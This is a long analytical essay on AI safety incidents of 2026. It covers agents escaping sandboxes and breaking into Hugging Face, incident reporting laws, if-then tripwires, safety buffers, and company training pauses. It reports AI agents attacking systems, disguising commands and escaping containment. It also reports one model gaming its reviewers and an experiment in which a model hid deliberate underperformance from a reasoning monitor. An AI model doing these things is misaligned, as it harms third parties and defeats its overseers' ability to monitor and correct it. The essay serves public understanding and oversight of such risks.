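The event was less of a surprise inside OpenAI. An employee who spoke to Booth anonymously said that it felt like a big warning shot from the outside, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Models had escaped sandboxes before, and staff always tried to patch the gaps, though the employee doubted that anyone could patch everything. The day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system after the system escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic had described how a researcher received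 an email from a model that wasn't supposed to be able to send one.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents at all the major AI companies.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how engineers can see a fault that is unacceptable under their own rules, find that nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions come to regard the fault as normal. This can happen even when nobody is careless. For example, an OpenAI responder who has watched agents cheat on tests for months has good reason to think the next case is another cheating agent, and will usually be right.

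A run of harmless incidents is poor evidence that the next will be harmless. If each incident carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed would still be about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰), compared with 100 per cent if there were no risk. Such a run should therefore reassure people only slightly, though in practice it probably reassures them a great deal.

Normalisation also means that the people who see the most evidence may be the least alarmed by it. The break-in alarmed outsiders partly because it was the first they had heard of. If OpenAI had disclosed every earlier escape as it happened, the public would have been better informed in July, but perhaps also less alarmed.

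### A warning shot as a conclusion

The essayist Gwern argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that people can interpret the same warning sign differently. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Some people saw an early sign of AI turning against humans. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, saw a bug to patch. Many others found it funny, and some soon set Sydney's outbursts to music.

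Gwern claims that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a warning shot falls short of disaster, people see a failure that did little harm, and they can take it either as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern gives the Cold War as an example. Some people are horrified by how often commanders nearly used nuclear weapons, while others point out that nobody did use them and conclude that the system worked.

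Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little unless they say in advance what would count as one, because they can decide afterwards whether an event qualifies. Gwern also expected the early examples to look clumsy or even adorable, like a small child's threats, which adults laugh at because they know nearly all children grow out of them.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the first part of Gwern's argument better than the second. There was nothing adorable about 700 agents working together to attack a company, and people still disagreed about whether it was a warning. But the argument can be taken too far, because some conclusions have better support than others, and facts did change minds here, at least among people who looked closely. Cotra expected to find a few stray agents but concluded that she had seen a major warning shot.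 She was already worried about AI, though, so her reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptic would have reacted.

One proposed remedy is the "retroactive" if-then commitment. If asked in 2020 what should make developers pause, people might well have named an AI that behaves deceptively or one that pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least look like both, and development has continued. Advocates think companies should act as though they had promised in 2020 to pause if this happened, and should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

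Imagining what people in 2020 would have promised to pause over is a good way to notice how far one's standards have moved. It works less well as a rule for action because nobody made those promises, and whoever imagines them now already knows what happened and can choose wording that today's models would violate. Also, a person in 2020 might have listed deception because they assumed that only a very capable system would attempt it. Researchers have since learned that fairly weak systems do it too, and changing a threshold in response to that would be ordinary learning. A changed standard may be justified if the person can point to something they learned about the models. If their only reason is that nothing bad has happened yet, it is the sort of normalisation that Gwern describes.

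### How far evidence moves sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or something comparably bad. The institute wanted to find out in advance what would change their minds. The worried group were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for *cruxes*, questions due to be answered by 2030 that would shift their estimates the most.

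Discussion barely changed either group's estimates. The worried group's typical estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), therefore presents the exercise as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find evidence before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics expected to become more worried if this happened, and the worried group expected to become somewhat less worried if it didn't. According to a secondhand account, the sceptics' estimate would rise only to about 1 per cent after such a finding, and to just 0.25 per cent after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. It seems odd that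 so many deaths would raise their estimate less than a test result would, but perhaps the sceptics assumed that governments would respond forcefully to the deaths.

A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a tenfold increase, so the sceptics would be treating the evidence as about ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that wasn't. They would end up at only 1 per cent because they started so low. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would take someone from 0.12 per cent to about 11 per cent, and a third would take them above 50 per cent. Warning signs could therefore persuade sceptics as they accumulate, if people give the third sign as much weight as the first, though normalisation makes that less likely.

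The worried group couldn't have moved very far upwards either, for a different reason. A consistent forecaster's current estimate P is an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer to the crux:

P = e × P₁ + (1 − e) × P₀,

where e is the chance they give to the evidence appearing, P₁ is their estimate if it does and P₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Take a forecaster at 20 per cent who thinks that the evidence is 80 per cent likely to appear. Even if its absence would reassure them completely, so that P₀ is zero, P₁ can be no more than 25 per cent. They have already allowed for most of the bad news. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent who would go to 1 per cent must have given the evidence at most a 12 per cent chance of appearing. A warning sign mainly moves people who didn't expect it, and the people asking for a pause mostly did.

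The July incident probably doesn't settle this crux. The agents did acquire resources that nobody had meant them to have. But the runs of the agents coordinating the attack had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity then declined, which falls short of avoiding a shutdown. A sceptic from the 2023 study could reasonably say that the condition had not been met, while Cotra expects something close to meeting it within months.

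### What developers have to report

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that both apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in injured nobody, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The thresholds cover the harm that the incident itself risked, not what a stronger system might do later.

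Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that with a bar this high, only the most serious incidents would be reported. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Either way, the act does not take effect until January 2027.

California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Agents that disguised their commands might meet this definition, but a company that regards the episode as cheating on an exam could decide that it has nothing to report. The duty to disclose then depends on the company's interpretation, and outsiders would need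 the disclosure to dispute it.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting in some respects. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and there is no minimum of 50 victims. A voluntary code accompanying the Act gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear whether these duties cover an incident like this one, because the Act regulates models on the European market and the prototype that did most of the damage was for internal use only.

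None of these laws could have shortened the week in which OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. METR's proposal starts before the reporting stage. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Under such a system, the notes that agents left for one another in May might have reached someone with time to investigate their purpose.

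## Thresholds that developers set in advance

In the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had to judge each alert as it arrived, sometimes while the test was still running. With an if-then commitment, developers make part of that judgement in advance, at a calmer time. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to argue publicly for such commitments, and he explains one in detail in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

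### One commitment, step by step

His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and hardly any of those people want to. The worry is that a model could give expert advice to anyone who wants to make one.

Under Karnofsky's definition, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a certain kind of user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. This user has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

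The developer then needs a test. The ideal test would give the model to one group of determined novices, withhold it from another, and compare how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody could run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a pathogen that is about as hard to work with but doesn't spread between people. They can have a human expert advise novices over Slack in place of the model, then read the transcripts to see where the novices get stuck. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote.

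Such questions are much better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that does well may still be far from able to do so. By 2026 the best models were doing well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a virology test with an alarm level of 31 per cent, about what a strong expert scores. Astra scored 56 per cent. OpenAI put Astra in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

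The result can also depend on how testers count refusals. Astra scored 63 per cent on a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the alarm level of 80 per cent. But it had declined to answer many of them, and its score rises to 90 per cent if those refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI used the higher figure because refusals could otherwise hide the model's knowledge.

Karnofsky expected easy tests to stop being useful, so in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) he proposes pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might have to coach an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a practical way left to show that. Karnofsky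 thinks the developer should then act as though the model may well have it.

The "then" half of his example has two parts. Safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both are needed, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. To check the first part, the developer can ask a team of specialists to try to get the advice, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. If either protection isn't ready, the developer waits until it is.

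### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky wants a tripwire to mark an ability that could plausibly cause harm beyond the risks society already faces. The ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description has to be precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval. The possible damage should be very large, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Protections against it should also be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones immediately without an elaborate commitment.

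The requirement for large damage rules out some abilities that sound alarming. If a model were very good at fraud, for example, early cases might lead banks to improve their detection before losses became enormous. Karnofsky ended up with six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

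OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar criteria but sets a higher threshold for harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company dropped persuasion from the framework that year because it did not fit this definition. The framework also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes many of the gradual harms that a pause would do little about anyway. People applying fairly similar criteria can evidently disagree about which dangers deserve a tripwire.

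The main attraction of a tripwire is that it costs little while the danger is absent, which is also why people who disagree about the danger can both accept it. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, t the cost of testing for it, and C the cost of the protections and any delay. If the test never misses a dangerous model but raises a false alarm for a fraction f of safe ones, the expected cost is

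t + [p + (1 − p) × f] × C.

Suppose that testing costs 1, protections cost 100 and are required only if testing shows they are needed, and there are no false alarms. A sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance that the protections will be needed expects a total cost of 6, while a worried person who puts the chance at 80 per cent expects 81. Requiring the protections immediately would cost 100 regardless of who was right.

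False alarms make such a rule harder to agree on. If the test also flags a fifth of safe models, the sceptic's expected loss rises from 6 to 25, but the worried person's rises only from 81 to 85. So the two will tend to disagree about how sensitive the test should be, even after agreeing on the principle.

Karnofsky also noted that commitments help test designers know what to look for and managers know what to prepare. Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of having the next level of protections ready in time. Karnofsky hoped that companies would work out by trial and error which rules were practical, so that governments could later turn those into law.

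### The distance between the alarm and the danger

A developer that tests its models only occasionally needs to set its warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability, because a model could pass that level between tests. The gap between the two is called a *safety buffer*.

Suppose a developer measures progress by the computing power used in training. It tests after every fourfold increase and sets a warning threshold at one-sixth of the level where it expects the danger to begin. In the worst case, a model falls just below the threshold in one test and reaches about two-thirds of the danger level by the next, so the developer is still warned before the danger begins. If the developer tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could go from just below the threshold to a third beyond the danger level with no test in between.

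Tests can also underestimate a model. People find better prompts and tools after a model comes out, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. If b is the size of the buffer, g the growth between tests and e the improvement that people may later get out of the same model, the developer needs

b > g × e.

If computing power grows fourfold between tests, a sixfold buffer also covers better tools that are worth up to 1.5 times as much computing power. If better tools turned out to be worth a doubling, the combined increase would be eightfold and the buffer would be too small.

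The calculation assumes that the developer stops training when the alarm goes off. If it keeps training while it builds the protections, the buffer must also cover the growth during that time. For instance, if the measured quantity doubles every four months and the protections take eight months to build, the buffer must be four times larger. A company willing to pause can therefore set its alarm closer to the danger and have fewer false alarms, while one that never wants to pause needs a much earlier alarm and will probably have to pay for protections that turn out to be unnecessary.

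None of this helps much if the estimate of the danger level is badly wrong. A sixfold buffer doesn't protect against a danger that starts at a tenth of the expected level, and nobody has observed the level at which a model becomes able to coach a novice through making a weapon.

OpenAI could confirm that it had reached one of its thresholds only after months of faster progress. Its framework rates AI self-improvement as "Critical", the highest level, if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. If "several" means four, the company would have made about 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate by then. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers an earlier one as an alternative, an AI agent that does research better than people, though that is harder to define.

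### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. They agreed to choose the thresholds with input from governments where appropriate, and to explain their choices. In the text reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, they also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

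This is about as strong as a voluntary promise can be, but it leaves each company to set its own thresholds and judge its own protections. Late that year Karnofsky observed that companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they arrived at them. He didn't blame them, since a company that waited for thorough research might wait years while its models improved.

The table compares the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in 2024 with the version that OpenAI adopted in April 2025.

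| Framework | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, as of 2024 | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after protections, and develop further only those rated "high" or lower |
| Anthropic, as of 2024 | Pause release and development as needed to keep its promised protections in place |
| Google DeepMind, as of 2024 | Put release or development on hold if protections were late, or add measures such as more precise early tests |
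| OpenAI, 2025 | Release "High" models only with sufficient safeguards, and at "Critical" halt development until it has specified the safeguards and security required |

Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion. It had not tied specific protections to each threshold and would choose them case by case. If protections were late, it could improve its tests instead of stopping development, provided it thought the better tests would keep models from crossing a threshold unprotected. OpenAI's earlier version had a fairly clear rule about which models it could keep developing. Its 2025 version uses the stronger word "halt", but lets development resume once the company has written down which protections it needs.

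The company also decides whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Test scores inform the group's judgement but do not determine it, so whether a model has reached even a numerical threshold is partly a matter of opinion.

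The law covers only some of the commitments that developers make. In a separate document on its duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the company broke a promise to follow one of those practices, its board and staff might be the only people who could do much about it.

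### Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, which had been one of the clearest promises in the field. Anthropic was the company most closely associated with caution.

The usual argument for making such a pledge conditional is that less careful rivals would take the place of a company that stopped. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if a competitor that had made none was close to building a more capable model. He thought in 2024 that this was probably not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments.

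OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause, which lets the company weaken its protections but not abandon its commitment. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

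An escape clause is most likely to apply when the race is close, which is also when people are most tempted to cut corners and when a pause might matter most. One company's exception can also trigger another's. Suppose that two companies would both rather stop, but each has promised to do so only if the other is not about to overtake it. Each can look at the other's progress and conclude that its own promise no longer applies, so both can continue without breaking their promises.

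A conditional promise still has some advantage over an unconditional one that the company would break under pressure, because regulators and competitors can plan around it more safely. Karnofsky had warned from the start against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He treated them as prototypes for regulation, and even those that fail can show where laws are needed.

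Anthropic can still delay models without the pledge, as it did for six weeks in November, but its leaders made that decision at the time. A commitment made in advance lets outsiders tell when a stop is due and complain if it doesn't happen. Now that Anthropic has dropped the pledge, they have less to hold it to.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any category. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

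At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards also had to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

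*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, said that a critical capability on the original framework's scale meant the developer should "not train further" and should ideally return to an earlier version of the model.

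OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it had been unable to rule out the Critical level when it assessed the question the night before. It introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs were still on hold. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, which began on 3 September.

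OpenAI can defend this under the wording of its framework. The promise to halt applies to models at the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical but had not determined it. By then it had also published a list of security requirements and a general account of what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. If these count as the missing standard, the reason for a halt no longer existed by the time the halt formally began.

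That defence probably meets the letter of the rule, but the rule required little. A company could comply by writing the standard on the day a model reached the threshold, without stopping any work. It is also hard to see the point of declaring a model possibly Critical if the main consequence of the Critical level applies only once the company is certain. To its credit, OpenAI applied stronger safeguards on suspicion alone, and its framework calls for extra safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level.

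The expected update to the framework seems to have come too late. On 18 August OpenAI still described the revision as something it would do, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. The announcement of 1 September repeated the definition from April 2025. The update was expected rather than promised, but if it had been timely, outsiders would have known what "sufficient" meant before OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient. The company also had some notice, since it had released its first model at the High level in cybersecurity in February, six months before it began to suspect that Astra was Critical.

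### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI defends the safeguards partly by comparing Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When tested with requests designed to get round limits on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and Sol refused 59 per cent. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Staff responding to a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

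The system card also describes experiments in which OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11 per cent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol in general. But OpenAI also used tests to conclude that Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below even the High level in AI self-improvement, and such conclusions are less secure if a model can underperform unnoticed.

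In cybersecurity the company may have erred on the side of caution. Its experts gave Astra the goal of attacking a browser and no further guidance. The model broke into a version lacking some of the usual defences after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking ability, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. A company determined to avoid the Critical label could have used those results to argue that two successes did not amount to "many" systems.

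OpenAI appears to have applied its threshold in good faith, and reaching it affected how the company handled the model. It is less clear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was already pausing work in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It is also unclear whether OpenAI always kept its promise to make development safe. It required monitoring of all Astra's work with tools only after it suspected, on 7 August, that Astra had reached the Critical level. If Astra had its hacking ability for some weeks before anyone measured it, the controls during those weeks were too weak, which a safety buffer is meant to prevent.

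For the release, the company wrote the standard when it already needed it, judged that it had met the standard, and published only a summary of the report behind that judgement. The full report could help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders cannot confirm from the summary that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI has since changed the procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A tripwire stops work only if a test finds something dangerous, whereas these reviews hold a model back until someone has made the case for moving it on. A missed test result is therefore less likely to let a model through. The company still decides whether the case is good enough, although it has also asked for thresholds shared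 by all developers, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

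## What AI companies stopped after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI held back some of its work on Astra because of a threshold it had set in advance. Most of the other pauses of 2026 followed no such rule, and the companies decided what to stop as they went along. Much of what they stopped was *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. In every case in the table, the developer itself made the decision.

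| Who decided, and when | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | How long | Restart condition | Outside check of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | None reported |
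| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | None reported |
| Anthropic, late July | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, and briefly its own | Lower-risk training | Over by 31 August | Better-sealed tests, live monitoring, rules for testers | None reported, but a METR review of the incidents was planned |
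| Anthropic, after the same incidents | The same | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor, plus review by hand for some tasks | The same |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got online on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days by OpenAI's count, to 1 October | Gap closed and more attack tests done | None reported |
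| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | Open-ended | None reported | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Not applicable yet |

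### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in was broader than the two-week pause it later announced. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, and its staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

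The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and it seems to have been over by the time OpenAI announced it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. According to Fortune, it also said that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The break-in was probably not the only cause of the pause, though without it OpenAI might well not have stopped when it did.

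OpenAI set a more demanding restart condition for its largest planned run. It said it would first use smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It let the large run go ahead ten days later. OpenAI had not said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had gathered enough in those ten days.

OpenAI had done something similar before, when it withdrew a model built for long tasks from internal use, then restored limited access several weeks before telling the public. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since then. The company had deliberately made the first version of the new controls cautious and adjusted it later.

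### Anthropic before and after July

Anthropic might not have paused in July without OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted it to review its own past tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment.

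Anthropic stopped outside firms from testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning *environments*, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then it had resumed both the outside and internal tests and most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for better monitoring.

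Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the announcement as Anthropic doing the same as OpenAI. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* also drew a parallel, but said that Anthropic's training pause appeared smaller. That is hard to check because Anthropic did not give exact dates or say what share of its training it had stopped.

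The same statement describes two stops earlier in the year over problems that had caused no public incident. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was learning to please whatever was scoring it. For instance, it addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't learned the habit.

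In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, and returned those to use only after staff had fixed them. At about the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its old work.

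The April freeze was arguably better designed than most of the pauses that followed. Anthropic acted on a problem it could measure, before any outsider was harmed, and set clear conditions for ending the freeze. But the freeze did not prevent the July incidents, because the security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It also missed some flawed environments, which stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

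The public learned of the February and April stops only because Anthropic chose to describe them months later. Other developers may have made similar stops and never mentioned them, so any count of the stops in 2026 is probably too low.

### The September pause

Reports give two dates for the September incident. NDTV, in a wire story about OpenAI's blog post, gives 2 September. OpenAI's incident report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, gives 20 September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said in October that it had resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also gives 20 September. The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a dropped zero.

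OpenAI's report links the pause to an incident on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out. An agent in training was working on a search task without access to the live internet, and found a way to put questions to a public chatbot. There is some confusion about the cause, however. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and it announced the pause within hours. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, presents the review and the pause together.

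The figure of 11 days may overstate the length of the wider pause. On 20 September OpenAI stopped only the affected run, and it later decided to stop everything else. If it made that decision on 25 September, as the Associated Press account suggests, the wider pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but still paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports the same scope. OpenAI took the incident seriously because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security after Hugging Face. The company had also argued in writing that the training was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent had just shown that it could. Staff might easily have dismissed this incident after a series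 of worse ones, but the specific safety claim seems to have made that harder, because even a harmless event could prove it wrong.

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was top-priority, that was about five times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows.

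OpenAI gave two versions of its restart condition. In the incident report, it said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more attack tests. In a statement to the press, it said it would resume when it was confident in having additional safeguards. An outsider with enough access could check whether OpenAI had met the first condition, but the second depends on the company's own confidence. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in software it used. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

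### Two delayed models

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's timeline for 28 September. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt kept customers from getting a model that might overstep its instructions, but it did not by itself restrict what the model could do inside OpenAI, where the September incident had taken place.

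Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, is longer than any of the pauses whose length is known. The company postponed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident or concern had prompted the delay and Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

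The longest delay did not follow an incident, which counts slightly against the warning-sign theory. But there had been other warnings, such as METR's study of Anthropic's faster progress, which had come out earlier that month. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Perhaps gradually accumulating evidence persuaded him when no single event had. He might also have ordered the delay anyway, because he had been calling for slower development since September.

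In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He was arguing against stopping the whole field, while Anthropic had only postponed one stage of one model's training.

Rivals kept launching models during these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported, two days after OpenAI's agent got online. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, though Google restricted access at first. Both companies had presumably done most of the training before OpenAI paused, so they would probably have launched the models around then anyway. A pause in training affects models released months later. OpenAI itself began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing its August pause.

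### What the companies understood when they restarted

Companies can make it safe to restart by repairing the containment, so that a misbehaving model can't get out, or by finding out why the model misbehaved and changing it. In 2026 they mostly resumed once they had repaired the containment, but before they had finished diagnosing and changing the model.

OpenAI's two-week pause seems to have ended before 18 August. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the agents' motives on 26 August, although OpenAI may have known some of them earlier. The large run that restarted on 28 August is the best candidate for an exception, because its restart condition mentioned alignment and those findings were available by then. OpenAI's tests also showed Astra behaving better than its predecessor, but those results do not explain why the earlier model attacked Hugging Face.

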